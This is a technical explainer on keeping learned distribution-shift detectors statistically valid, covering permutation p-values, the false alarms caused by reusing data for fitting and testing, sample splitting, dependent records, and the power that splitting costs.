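# Valid testing with learned detectors of distribution shift: sample splitting, selective inference and their cost in power

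## What is a learned shift detector, and why can it not be tested on its own training data?

A shift detector is a statistical procedure for deciding whether new data come from the same distribution as earlier data. Engineers use shift detectors mainly to monitor machine-learning models after deployment, because the accuracy measured before release holds only for inputs of the same kind. Classical tests, such as the t-test for a difference in means and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for a difference between two cumulative distributions, work well only on one-dimensional data. Images and text have far more dimensions, so designers of modern detectors first fit a classifier, a measure of similarity or a set of features to data. A detector built this way is called a learned detector.

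Learning makes a detector more sensitive, but it can also make the detector's stated error rate wrong. Any two finite samples differ somewhere by chance, and a procedure that searches for differences will find these too. If an analyst fits a detector to two samples and then tests those same samples as though the detector had been chosen beforehand, false alarms occur far more often than the nominal rate. Statisticians can correct this in several ways, such as splitting the data or recomputing the threshold, but most of these reduce the ability to detect real shifts.

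In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) monitored two publicly released neural networks that detect conditions such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. They set aside 2,000 images as a reference pool. For each check, they took 200 reference images and 200 new ones, reduced each image to 64 numbers summarising the network's internal representation of it, and computed the distance between the two groups. The new images were blurred, rotated or darkened in some checks and clean in others. The distance is positive even when the new images are clean, because two groups of 200 images never match exactly. The monitor therefore needs a threshold above which a distance counts as a shift.

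The rule matters because someone has to act on an alarm. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024) proposed the same kind of check for software that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. Under this proposal, the manufacturer must respond to an alarm by looking for the cause and reassessing the device's benefits and risks.

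### The test and its error rates

The reference data come from a distribution P, and the new data come from a distribution Q. The null hypothesis is that P = Q, meaning there is no shift. A two-sample test uses both samples to compute a single number, the test statistic, for which large values are evidence of a shift. The test rejects the null hypothesis and raises an alarm when the statistic exceeds a threshold.

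The false alarm rate of such a test, also called the type I error rate, is the probability that it rejects when P = Q. The analyst fixes a level α, usually 0.05, and the test is valid at that level if its false alarm rate is at most α. Power is the probability that the test rejects when there is a shift, and it depends on the shift and the sample size. For example, Koch and colleagues found that one learned detector caught a shift towards poorer image quality in 14% of trials with 10 test images, 81% with 100 and 100% with 500. Power means little without validity, because a test that always rejects has a power of 100%.

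The p-value is the probability, if P = Q, of a statistic at least as large as the observed one. Rejecting when p ≤ α gives a valid test. For most statistics on complex data, this probability has no known formula, so the usual solution is a permutation test.

1. Compute the statistic on the two samples as they are.
2. Pool all the observations, shuffle the sample labels (the tags "reference" and "new") and compute the statistic again. Repeat this B times.
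3. Count the number b of shuffles whose statistic is at least as large as the original one, and set

$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

If P = Q, the pooled observations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The true labelling is then one more random labelling, so its statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values and lands in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. Badea and colleagues used 999 shuffles for each check, so their smallest possible p-value was 0.001.

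Leaving the added ones out of the formula makes the test invalid. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, worked out the false alarm rate of the more intuitive estimate b/B. For a statistic without ties, it is (⌊Bα⌋ + 1)/(B + 1), where ⌊Bα⌋ is Bα rounded down. With 20 shuffles and α = 0.05, the rate is 2/21, or 9.5%, nearly double the nominal level. With 1,000 shuffles it is 5.1%, which hardly matters for one test but does matter for an analyst who runs thousands. The version with the added ones is exact if the shuffles are all distinct and the statistic has no ties, and slightly conservative if shuffles can repeat. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes the same correction as adding the identity permutation, which leaves the data unshuffled, to the set of random ones.

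The ranking argument compares the values of a single function across all labellings. If the analyst built that function by looking at the true labelling, and keeps it fixed while shuffling, the true labelling's value is no longer equally likely to take any rank when there is no shift.

### Two statistics that can learn

The simplest learned detector is the classifier two-sample test, which turns the comparison of two samples into a classification problem. The idea goes back at least to Friedman in 2003, and *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure. The test labels every reference observation 0 and every new observation 1, shuffles the pooled data, and divides them into a training part and a test part. It then trains a classifier on the training part to predict the label and compares the classifier's accuracy on the test part with chance.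 If P = Q, the labels carry no information, and the number of correct answers among n held-out observations follows a binomial distribution with success probability one half. With 200 held-out observations, the classifier has to get at least 113 right before the test rejects at the 5% level.

The other common statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It starts from a kernel k(x, y), a function that measures how similar two observations are. A frequent choice is the Gaussian kernel, which equals 1 for identical observations and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by a parameter called the bandwidth. For n reference observations x and m new observations y, the standard unbiased estimate, as *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives it, is

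$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(x_i,x_{i'})+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(y_j,y_{j'})-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

The first term is the average similarity between pairs of reference observations, and the second is the average similarity between pairs of new ones. The formula adds these and subtracts twice the average similarity between a reference observation and a new one. If P = Q, pairs across the two samples are on average as similar as pairs within either sample, so the result is close to zero and can be slightly negative. If the samples differ in a way the kernel captures, the within-sample similarities are larger on average than the cross-sample ones, and the result is positive. For characteristic kernels, such as the Gaussian, the true MMD is zero only when P = Q.

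A characteristic kernel detects every shift given enough data, but that may be more data than anyone has, so researchers have looked at learning the kernel. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, passed the observations through a neural network before comparing them. They trained the network to maximise the estimated MMD² divided by its estimated standard deviation, a ratio that governs power in large samples. They also showed that, for a suitable kernel built from a classifier's binary outputs, the MMD equals the distance of the classifier's accuracy from one half. With either a learned kernel or a classifier, the analyst picks one statistic from a large family because it separates the two samples well.

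### What goes wrong when the data do both jobs

In the X-ray monitor, each of the two networks represents an image by 1,024 numbers before any reduction to 64. Suppose an engineer trains a linear classifier on those 1,024 numbers to tell the 200 reference images from the 200 new ones, then scores it on the same 400 images. Unless the images are arranged in some very special way, a linear rule in 1,024 dimensions can separate 400 points perfectly under any labelling. The accuracy is therefore 100%, and the binomial p-value is 2⁻⁴⁰⁰. The engineer would get the same result if all 400 images were drawn from one hospital's archive on one afternoon, so the test raises a false alarm every time there is no shift.

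Most reuse is milder, and a short calculation shows how it does its damage. Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, considered a list of candidate statistics τ₁, τ₂ and so on, each with its own threshold tᵢ, and wrote Aᵢ for the event that the data lead the analyst to choose candidate i. Exactly one of these events occurs, so the law of total probability gives

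$$P(\text{reject}\mid P=Q)=\sum_i P(\tau_i>t_i\mid A_i,\,P=Q)\;P(A_i\mid P=Q).$$

The overall false alarm rate is thus an average of conditional rates, each measured over the occasions when the analyst chose a particular candidate. An ordinary threshold instead controls the rate for candidate i over all occasions, whether or not it was chosen. The two rates are equal if the choice is independent of τᵢ, as when the analyst chooses on separate data. They differ when the analyst prefers candidates with large values, because a candidate is then chosen on the occasions when chance has pushed its value up.

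For the test to be valid, it would be enough for the false alarm rate conditional on each possible selection to equal α. Selective inference recomputes the thresholds to achieve this, and *DUAL* (2025) used it to hold the false alarm rate of a set of learned kernels at 5%.

#### The best of six statistics

Take six statistics that are independent and, if P = Q, standard normal. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 with probability 5%, so 1.645 is the right threshold for any one of them. The analyst computes all six and tests the largest against it. There is no alarm only if all six stay below, which has probability 0.95⁶, or about 74%. The false alarm rate is

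$$1-0.95^6\approx 0.26.$$

The law of total probability gives the same answer. By symmetry, each statistic is the largest one time in six. It exceeds 1.645 with probability 26% when it is the largest and about 0.7% when it is not. The weighted average of these is the nominal 5%, but the analyst reports a statistic only when it is the largest, so the 26% rate applies.

Six is a realistic number, since Kübler and colleagues ran experiments with six kernels, five Gaussian with different bandwidths and one linear. They used a form of the MMD estimate that is quick to compute. It averages over separate groups of four observations, two from each sample, and so is approximately normal. The six statistics are unlikely to be independent, because they all come from the same observations. *Data Gluttony* (2025) works through a simple example in which two treatment groups share one control group, which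 makes their tests positively dependent. Positive dependence reduces the inflation, because statistics that move together give fewer separate chances of a false alarm. If every pair of the six has correlation 0.5, the false alarm rate is about 19% instead of 26%, and it returns to 5% only if all six are identical.

#### The best direction

Training usually searches a continuum rather than a short list. Suppose the analyst can combine d base statistics with any weights. If P = Q, rescaling these statistics to remove their correlations gives a vector u of d independent standard normal variables. Each choice of weights corresponds to a direction in d-dimensional space, and the combined statistic is the signed length of u's projection onto that direction. If the direction is fixed beforehand, this statistic is also standard normal, and the 1.645 threshold is still correct.

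The direction that maximises the statistic is the direction of u itself, and the maximum is the length of u. That length follows a chi distribution with d degrees of freedom (the distribution of the square root of a sum of d squared standard normals). It can never be negative, and it grows roughly as the square root of d. For d = 2 it exceeds 1.645 with probability

$$e^{-1.645^2/2}\approx 0.26,$$

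so two base statistics with free weights do about as much harm as a choice among six independent ones. For d = 10 the average length is about 3.1 when there is no shift at all, and the false alarm rate is about 99%.

False alarm rates at the threshold 1.645, nominally 5%, grow as follows:

| Number of base statistics | Largest one, if independent | Best weighted combination |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
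| 2 | 10% | 26% |
| 6 | 26% | 84% |
| 10 | 40% | 99% |

(The figure for one statistic is 10% because the "best combination" can still take either sign.) A neural network has far more than ten adjustable weights. The comparison is loose, because training does not find the optimal weights and the statistics are not exactly normal, but it gives no reason to expect a small error.

Experiments support the calculation. Kübler and colleagues included an uncorrected method that learned the weights on all the data, with a restriction on the allowed directions, and then tested on the same data against the ordinary normal threshold. On samples without a shift, drawn from one-dimensional Gaussians, mixtures of Gaussians and small images of handwritten digits, it was the only method compared that failed to keep the false alarm rate at 5%. In another experiment, the two distributions differed but had the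 same first three moments, and the first three kernels could detect only differences in those moments. Valid tests using these kernels rejected in about 5% of trials, as they should. The uncorrected test rejected more often because it did not control false alarms, but on a chart of power the extra rejections look like an advantage.

### Less obvious forms of reuse

Few practitioners would report a classifier's accuracy on its own training data. The same error mostly comes from smaller decisions that do not feel like training.

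- Choosing the bandwidth. An analyst who tries five bandwidths and keeps the one with the largest MMD, or the smallest p-value, is taking the best of five statistics. Adjusting the bandwidth by gradient ascent searches a continuum.
- Early stopping. A network trained for 200 epochs (passes through the training data) is a sequence of 200 detectors. Stopping where accuracy on the test part peaks selects the best of these, even though the network never trained on the test part.
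- Feature selection. Suppose the analyst first keeps the features that differ most between the two samples, using all the data, and divides the data only afterwards. *Molecular signatures from omics data* warns that in this order a classifier can reach a perfect error rate on randomly assigned labels. *Recursive SVM feature selection and sample classification for mass-spectrometry and microarray data* describes a suitable demonstration, with 100 samples of 1,000 pure-noise features divided at random into two fake classes. About 50 of those features will differ between the classes at the 5% level.
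- Tuning by cross-validation. Cross-validation scores each observation with a classifier trained without it, which seems safe. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, examined what happens when the same scores also serve to pick the classifier's settings. On data with no difference between the classes the true error is 50% for every setting. The smallest of many noisy estimates of 50% will usually lie below it.
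- Trying several detectors or random seeds. Ten training runs that differ only in the seed are ten candidates, strongly correlated ones perhaps. The attempts that never reach the write-up count as well.
- Setting the threshold after seeing the scores.

The last item has long been documented in cancer research, where it concerns the value that separates "high" from "low" levels of a tumour marker. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, described the usual procedure, which is to test every observed value as a cutpoint and report the one with the lowest p-value as "optimal". *TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* applied this procedure to the activity of one gene in brain tumours and obtained p = 0.0041 for a link with survival in one group of patients. Correcting for the choice of cutpoint raised this to 0.094. In a second group, the correction raised p from 0.0295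 to 0.498. Someone using a shift detector may be tempted to do the same if they look at the classifier's scores on both samples before deciding which score should count as "looks new".

In *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, Chen and Lei (2026) train a "distinguisher" to tell real data from data generated by the model under evaluation. They list the double use of data as one of three questions their procedure must settle.

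### Which choices are harmless

Looking at the data before a test does not always invalidate the test. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* makes this point and quotes Kriegeskorte and colleagues, who define double dipping as "the use of the same data for selection and selective ..." but add that it invalidates a test only if the statistic depends on the selection under the null hypothesis.

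For two-sample tests, it is useful to distinguish choices that depend on the sample labels from those that don't. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) used detectors of both kinds. Its MMD test set the bandwidth to the median distance between points in the pooled sample. This uses every observation, but shuffling the labels would not change it, so the permutation test remains valid. The other detector was a classifier trained to tell old images from new ones. Its training depends on the labels, so they trained it on one half of the data and tested it on the other. Similarly, according to *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, dividing patients at the median introduces no bias, but picking a cutpoint for its p-value does.

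Fitting to the reference sample alone also uses the labels, though less obviously, because it requires knowing which observations are the reference ones. Badea and colleagues derived the 64 summary numbers for the X-ray monitor from all 2,000 reference images, then drew the 200 reference images for each check from the same pool. The new images had no part in the fit, so the two groups were not quite exchangeable even when nothing had shifted. The researchers noted this dependence and tested the whole procedure on clean images, where they counted one or two false alarms in 30 checks, depending on the network and the type of monitor. That is somewhat reassuring, and the distortion is probably small because each check used only a tenth of the fitted images. But two alarms in 30 are compatible with any true rate between about 1% and 22%. Deriving the summary from the study's 4,000 further images,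 which were reserved for calibrating the networks' outputs, would have kept the images in the fit separate from those in the test.

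## How does sample splitting restore a valid false alarm rate?

Keeping the images used for fitting apart from those used for testing would have helped the X-ray monitor, and the same separation works for any learned detector. In sample splitting, the analyst trains on one part of the data and tests on the rest:

1. Divide the reference sample at random into a training part and a held-out part, and do the same with the new sample.
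2. Build the detector on the two training parts. This covers every choice that depends on the sample labels, including the features, the settings, the stopping point and the direction of difference that will count as evidence.
3. Freeze the detector.
4. Compute the test statistic on the two held-out parts.
5. Run a permutation test on the held-out observations, with the detector still frozen, to get a p-value p. If theory supplies the statistic's distribution under P = Q, the analyst can use that instead.
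6. Raise an alarm if p ≤ α.

Shuffling the labels takes little compute because the detector never changes. With a classifier, the analyst scores each held-out observation once, and each shuffle only reassigns the labels.

### Why the split is enough

Write D for everything that shaped the detector: the training parts, the random seeds and the analyst's decisions. Suppose that P = Q and that all observations are independent. The held-out observations then come from a single distribution, and D carries no information about them. Once D takes some value d, the statistic is a fixed function and the held-out observations are still exchangeable. A permutation test needs nothing more, so

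$$P(p\le\alpha\mid D=d)\le\alpha\quad\text{for every }d.$$

Averaging over the possible values of D gives

$$P(p\le\alpha)=E\big[P(p\le\alpha\mid D)\big]\le\alpha.$$

The overall false alarm rate is still an average of conditional rates, as it was when the analyst picked the best of six statistics. With sample splitting, none of those rates can exceed α, because the statistic is computed without the data that determined the choice. *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2020) states this result for classifiers, for every sample size and number of dimensions.

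This argument does not depend on the quality of the detector. If training fails and a network outputs the same number for every observation, all the shuffles tie with the original labelling and p = 1. If the network's scores are unrelated to the shift, the test rejects at most about 5% of the time, whether or not there is a shift. Bad training therefore reduces power but does not affect validity. The training data do not even have to come from P and Q. For example, an analyst who expects blurred images can train a detector on artificially blurred copies of the reference training part.

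The guarantee also holds separately for each detector that training could have produced, and experiments can check this. On simulated data, Liu and colleagues trained each detector once, applied it to 100 fresh pairs of samples, and repeated both steps ten times. When there was no shift, the rejection rates stayed near the nominal 5%.

### Held-out accuracy, with a worked example

The classifier two-sample test already includes a sample split. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that the analyst may choose freely among models, for instance by cross-validation, as long as the choice uses only the training part.

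Take 200 reference and 200 new observations and hold out half of each. Suppose the frozen classifier labels 114 of the 200 held-out observations correctly. Under the binomial null distribution, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is √(200/4), or 7.07, so

$$z=\frac{114-100}{7.07}\approx1.98.$$

This gives a one-sided p-value of 0.024. The exact binomial probability of 114 or more correct labels is slightly higher, 0.028, because the normal approximation does not correct for counts being whole numbers.

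The binomial distribution would be exactly right if an independent fair coin toss had decided the class of each held-out observation. Here the class sizes are fixed at 100 each, which can lower the variance. Let q be the probability that the frozen classifier labels an observation "new" when P = Q. The classifier is then right about a new observation with probability q and about a reference observation with probability 1 − q. Either way, the variance per observation is q(1 − q), so the number of correct labels has variance 200q(1 − q). This equals the binomial variance of 50 if q is one half and is smaller otherwise. A binomial test is therefore too conservative when the classifier gives one label much more often than the other.

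A permutation test adapts to this automatically, because it shuffles the true labels and keeps the classifier's predictions. If the classifier labels K observations "new" and H of those really are new, the number of correct labels is 100 − K + 2H. Under shuffling, H follows a hypergeometric distribution, the distribution of the number of red balls in K draws without replacement from an urn with 100 red and 100 white ones. There is no need for random shuffles in this case, since the formula covers all possible labellings (it is Fisher's exact test in its one-sided form). The same 114 correct labels can give very different p-values:

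| Method | Classifier labels 100 of 200 "new" | Classifier labels 20 of 200 "new" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation to the binomial | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Exact binomial | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| Normal, with a separate variance for each class | 0.023 | 0.0003 |
| Exact permutation | 0.033 | 0.0008 |

In the right-hand column, 17 of the 20 observations that the classifier labels "new" are new. This is much stronger evidence than the left-hand column, which amounts to 57 out of 100, but the binomial test does not distinguish between them.

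The permutation p-value in the left-hand column is slightly higher than the binomial one because, with K fixed, the number of correct labels changes in steps of two. With 112 correct labels, the permutation p-value would be 0.06, so the test rejects only at 114 or more, and its actual false alarm rate is 3.3% instead of 5%. Kim and colleagues warn that shuffling only the held-out labels produces few distinct accuracies, which can make the threshold stricter than necessary.

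The third row of the table uses their normal approximation. If Ê₀ and Ê₁ are the held-out error rates among the n₀ reference and n₁ new observations, their test rejects when

$$\frac{\hat E_0+\hat E_1-1}{\sqrt{\hat E_0(1-\hat E_0)/n_0+\hat E_1(1-\hat E_1)/n_1}}<-z_\alpha,$$

where z_α is 1.645 for α = 0.05. This guarantees the level only in large samples. Giving the two classes equal weight matters when their sizes differ. With 150 reference and 50 new observations held out, a classifier that labels everything "reference" is right 75% of the time, and a comparison with one half would raise an alarm over nothing.

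### A deep kernel

Accuracy records only which side of the boundary each observation falls on. A kernel test can use more of the information. The deep kernel of Liu and colleagues has the form

$$k_\omega(x,y)=\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\kappa(\varphi_\omega(x),\varphi_\omega(y))+\varepsilon\big]\,q(x,y).$$

Here φ_ω is a neural network with parameters ω that turns an observation into features, κ is a Gaussian kernel on those features, and q is a Gaussian kernel on the raw observations. ε lies between 0 and 1. Because ε is positive, the combined kernel remains characteristic even if a badly trained network maps very different observations to the same features.

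The training criterion comes from a formula for power. Let n be the size of each sample, let r be the rejection threshold for n times the estimated MMD², and let σ²/n be the approximate variance of that estimate when there is a shift. With Φ the standard normal distribution function, the power in large samples is about

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt n\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma}-\frac{r}{\sqrt n\,\sigma}\right).$$

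The threshold r approaches a constant as n grows, so the second term shrinks while the first grows. The most powerful kernel is therefore approximately the one with the largest ratio J = MMD²/σ. Maximising the MMD alone would be a mistake, because multiplying the kernel by 100 multiplies the estimated MMD² by 100 but leaves the test unchanged.

Since the true ratio is unknown, the training procedure maximises an estimate of it. For each pair i, j, define

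$$H_{ij}=k(x_i,x_j)-k(x_i,y_j)-k(x_j,y_i)+k(y_i,y_j).$$

The average of H_ij over i ≠ j estimates MMD². Averaging H_ij over j for each i gives n averages, and the estimate of σ² is four times their variance plus a small constant λ (Liu and colleagues used 10⁻⁸), which keeps the denominator away from zero. Every operation is differentiable, so gradient ascent can adjust the network, both bandwidths and ε together. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimated ratio converges to the true one uniformly over a suitable range of parameters, so with enough data, a kernel that scores well in training should also do well on the held-out part. This result matters for power but not for validity, which only requires that the kernel is fixed before testing on the held-out part.

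After training, the analyst computes the MMD with the frozen kernel on the held-out observations and shuffles their labels. Without a split, the analyst would have to retrain the network for every shuffle for the permutation test to be correct.

Alibi Detect is the company Seldon's library of shift detectors, and Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.keops.learned_kernel module* documents a version of this test that splits the data automatically. By default, it trains the kernel on 75% of the data, computes the MMD on the remaining 25% and uses 100 permutations. With 200 observations per sample, the test would run on 50 from each. The module retrains the kernel from scratch for every new batch by default, though users can choose to continue from the previous one. Continuing requires care because, if the reference data are split afresh each time, a kernel from an earlier batch has already trained on some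 of the reference observations that are now held out.

### A learned witness function

The MMD can also be written in terms of a witness function, whose value at each point is the point's average similarity to the reference sample minus its average similarity to the new one. The squared MMD is the difference between the witness's means under P and Q. The deep-kernel test learns only the kernel on the training part and computes the witness from the held-out data. In *A Witness Two-Sample Test*, Kübler, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2021) proposed learning the whole witness on the training part, arguing that a kernel retains many features with little bearing on the difference between P and Q, and that these mostly add noise.

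Given a frozen witness h, the statistic is just a difference of held-out means,

$$\hat\tau=\frac1{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(x_i)-\frac1{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}h(y_j),$$

where n and m are now the sizes of the held-out parts. Because h does not depend on these observations, the central limit theorem applies, and the power is approximately

$$\Phi\big(\sqrt{n+m}\;\mathrm{SNR}(h)-z_\alpha\big),\qquad \mathrm{SNR}(h)=\frac{E_P[h]-E_Q[h]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_P[h]/c+\mathrm{Var}_Q[h]/(1-c)}},$$

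with c = n/(n + m). The test is one-sided, since training has already determined which sample should have the higher mean.

Standard machine-learning software does not maximise this signal-to-noise ratio, but Kübler, Stimper and colleagues (2022), in *AutoML Two-Sample Test*, showed that it doesn't have to. Label the reference observations 1 and the new ones 0, and fit h by least squares, weighting the reference terms by 1 − c and the new ones by c. After the best possible rescaling and shifting of h, the expected loss is

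$$\frac{c(1-c)}{1+\mathrm{SNR}(h)^2}.$$

A smaller loss therefore means a larger signal-to-noise ratio, and any good regression program can learn the witness. For samples of equal size, the ideal witness is the probability that an observation came from P, which a classifier trained in the usual way estimates. The analyst can use the classifier's scores directly as the witness, without rounding them to 0 or 1 and losing the information about its confidence.

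Calibrating the test involves storing the values of h on the held-out data and permuting them. The algorithm in the 2021 paper left out the 1 that is normally added to both the numerator and the denominator of the p-value. With its default of 200 permutations and a threshold of 0.05, this gives a false alarm rate of 11/201, or about 5.5%. The 2022 version includes the 1 in both places.

### What breaks the separation

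The proof requires the held-out observations to be exchangeable given everything that happened in training. This condition can fail even if the program never trains on a held-out observation.

Tuning on the held-out part is the most direct way to lose the valid false alarm rate, since the analyst is then testing the best of several candidates again. Trying a second random split because the first was disappointing has the same effect, and reporting the better of two such tests can raise a 5% false alarm rate to as much as 10%. If there are many versions to choose from, the analyst can use a third part of the data to choose among them. In *Doubly Robust Deep Kernel Tests for Structured Outcomes*, Leman, Bozkurt and colleagues (2026) trained their kernels on a learning sample, picked among saved versions on a validation sample, and computed the statistic on a test sample.

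#### Repeated records

Duplicates and repeated records of one person are harder to notice. For example, each sample might have 200 X-rays, two from each of 100 patients, with all the patients drawn from the same population. The analyst holds out a random half of each sample. For any held-out image, the chance that the same patient's other image is in the training part is 100/199, or about one half. If two images of one patient resemble each other more than they resemble anyone else's, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training image) gets all of these cases right. It gets about half of the others right by chance. The expected accuracy is therefore about 75%, or 150 of the 200 held-out images, which corresponds to z ≈ 7.1. The test would report a shift where there is none, because the classifier has matched patients. If the same patient appears in both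 the reference and the new sample, the error can go the other way, because the match then points to the wrong label and the test may miss a real shift.

Splitting by group, so that all of a patient's images go either to training or to the held-out part, makes the two parts independent again. But the held-out images of one patient still depend on each other, and shuffling their labels individually treats them as independent. In the extreme case where a patient's two images always get the same score, the true standard deviation of the statistic is √2 times what the test assumes, so a nominal 5% test has a false alarm rate of about 12%. With ten identical scores per patient, the rate is about 30%.

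The analyst therefore has to shuffle whole patients as well, or reduce each patient to one average score. The held-out part then has 50 independent units per sample instead of 100 images, which lowers the power. Either method requires records that identify the patients, and misses near-duplicates with different identifiers. The patients must also be exchangeable, which fails if the reference patients have five images each and the new ones have only one. Their average scores then have different variances even when the images follow the same distribution.

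#### Dependence over time

Data from a deployed system usually arrive in order, and neighbouring observations tend to be alike. A random split puts neighbours on both sides, so a flexible classifier can exploit patterns specific to one afternoon, much as it did with the patients. Splitting by time block helps. The analyst trains on one stretch of each sample, leaves a gap long enough for the dependence to fade, and tests on another stretch.

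Scores within the held-out stretch are still correlated. If successive scores have correlation 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further step, the variance of a long average is three times that of independent scores. An ordinary 5% test would then raise false alarms about 17% of the time. Shuffling whole blocks reduces the problem if the blocks are much longer than the correlation lasts, but there are seldom many such blocks. Three held-out blocks per sample allow only 20 labellings, so the p-value cannot be smaller than 0.05. With a single stretch of new data, such as one unusual week, no split makes it possible to distinguish a passing fluctuation from the start of a lasting shift.

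### Splitting when shuffling is not an option

Some monitoring questions have a null hypothesis that allows P and Q to differ. A hospital may not care that its patients have changed if a predictive model still works for all of them. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces a framework called SHIFT for this case. Its null hypothesis is that the model's performance has not fallen by more than a chosen tolerance in any subgroup above a chosen minimum size. SHIFT tests separately for falls caused by a change in the mix of inputs and falls caused by a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

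There are infinitely many possible subgroups, and the worst-looking one in any finite data set will look bad partly by chance. SHIFT therefore searches for a subgroup on one part of the data and tests the fall in performance on the rest. To look for a change in how outcomes depend on inputs, it fits one model to predict the error rate for each kind of case at the old site and another to do so at the new site. The candidate subgroup is all cases where the predicted increase exceeds the tolerance. Picking the wrong subgroup may cause the test to miss a real problem, but does not by itself create false alarms.

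Singh and colleagues applied this to a model that predicts whether heart-failure patients will return to hospital within 30 days. They examined its transfer from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. Average accuracy fell by 6.1%. The test for a change in the mix of inputs found a subgroup, 41.8% of the new hospital's data, in which accuracy fell by 15.4%. Further tests pointed to the number of emergency-department visits, which the two hospitals had extracted differently. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test was no longer significant.

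The old and new labels are not exchangeable under a null hypothesis of this kind, so SHIFT cannot calibrate by shuffling them. It relies instead on a large-sample normal approximation. Splitting alone does not make this approximation valid, because the statistic contains estimated quantities, such as the predicted error rates, whose errors bias it even when they come from separate data. In simulations where only the inputs had shifted, a version that plugged in the estimates without correcting for this bias falsely detected a change in how outcomes depend on inputs. A corrected version controlled the false alarm rate but lost power in some of the more detailed tests. The correction works only if the estimates improve quickly enough as the data grow.

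Leman and colleagues faced the same difficulty in testing whether two treatment policies lead to the same distribution of outcomes when doctors did not assign treatments at random. They proved that if there is no effect, their statistic approaches a standard normal distribution, conditional on all the training and selection. The proof requires sufficiently accurate estimates of who receives which treatment and with what result, but the learned kernel does not have to converge. In ten semi-synthetic medical-imaging experiments with a sample size of 1,500, the false alarm rate of the nominal 5% test ranged from 4.8% to 6.3%.

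## How much power does splitting cost?

Sample splitting reduces power because both the detector and the test have fewer observations to use. Many classifier tests lose more power by reducing each held-out score to a right or wrong answer. The size of each loss depends on how much the detector has to learn.

### When the statistic is fixed in advance

Suppose the analyst already has a good detector, perhaps one trained on artificially blurred images, and splits the data anyway. The training part then contributes nothing, and the whole cost comes from the smaller test. If the statistic is an average over n independent observations, the power formula for the witness test takes the form

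$$\Phi(\sqrt n\,\mathrm{SNR}-z).$$

Here SNR is the mean contribution of one observation divided by its standard deviation, and z is 1.645 at the 5% level. The product √n·SNR is the noncentrality, the expected value of the standardised statistic under the shift. *Zero-Flow Two-Sample Tests* (2026) gives a formula of this kind for a recent learned detector, where n counts only the held-out observations.

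A test with 80% power on the full sample has a noncentrality of 1.645 + 0.842, or 2.49. Testing on a fraction λ of the sample multiplies the noncentrality by √λ, so power falls to 76% with 90% of the data, 55% with 50%, and 30% with 20%.

To restore 80% power, the held-out part must be as large as the original sample. That takes twice as much data in total with an even split, and five times as much if only 20% is held out for the test. The loss of power is largest for moderate shifts. An even split lowers power from 99% to 88% for a large shift, and from 20% to 14% for a small one.

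### When the data must supply the direction

If the detector still has to learn where to look, the training observations do useful work. The simplest case is a shift in the mean of d measurements. Pair each new observation with a reference observation and subtract, which gives n difference vectors z₁, …, zₙ. Assume that the analyst has rescaled the measurements so that the d coordinates of each difference are independent with variance 1. The differences have a mean vector μ, which is zero if the mean has not shifted. The split test then works as follows:

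1. Average the (1 − λ)n training differences to get a direction w. This equals μ plus noise with variance 1/((1 − λ)n) in every coordinate.
2. Project each of the λn held-out differences onto w and average the projections.
3. Divide by the standard error of that average, which is |w|/√(λn).

Given w, the expected result is √(λn)·(w·μ)/|w|. In high dimension and with a weak shift, w·μ is close to |μ|², but w itself is nearly all noise, with a length of about √(d/((1 − λ)n)). Substituting both gives the noncentrality

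$$\sqrt{\lambda n}\;|\mu|^2\sqrt{\frac{(1-\lambda)n}{d}}=n\sqrt{\lambda(1-\lambda)}\,\frac{|\mu|^2}{\sqrt d}.$$

In *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics*, Kim and Ramdas (2020) proved a more general version of this formula for normal data whose dimension grows in proportion to the sample size. The formula is symmetric in the training and test shares, so an even split is best.

The natural full-sample counterpart averages the product zᵢ·zⱼ over all pairs of different observations. It estimates |μ|² and has noncentrality n|μ|²/√(2d). The split statistic is the same average restricted to pairs with one observation in each part. An even split keeps about n²/4 of the n²/2 pairs, which doubles the variance and divides the noncentrality by √2.

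With a fixed statistic, an even split also divides the noncentrality by √2, so in both cases 80% power falls to 55%. Recovering the lost power takes twice the data with a fixed statistic, because its noncentrality grows as √n. With a learned direction it takes only 1.41 times the data, because extra observations improve both the direction and the test, so the noncentrality grows as n.

The following table assumes that the corresponding full-sample statistic has 80% power. "Data needed" is the total sample size that would restore 80% power, as a multiple of the original sample.

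| Share of data in the test | Power, fixed statistic | Data needed | Power, learned direction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 1.1 | 28% | 2.4 |
| 75% | 69% | 1.3 | 45% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 55% | 2.0 | 55% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 34% | 4.0 | 45% | 1.6 |
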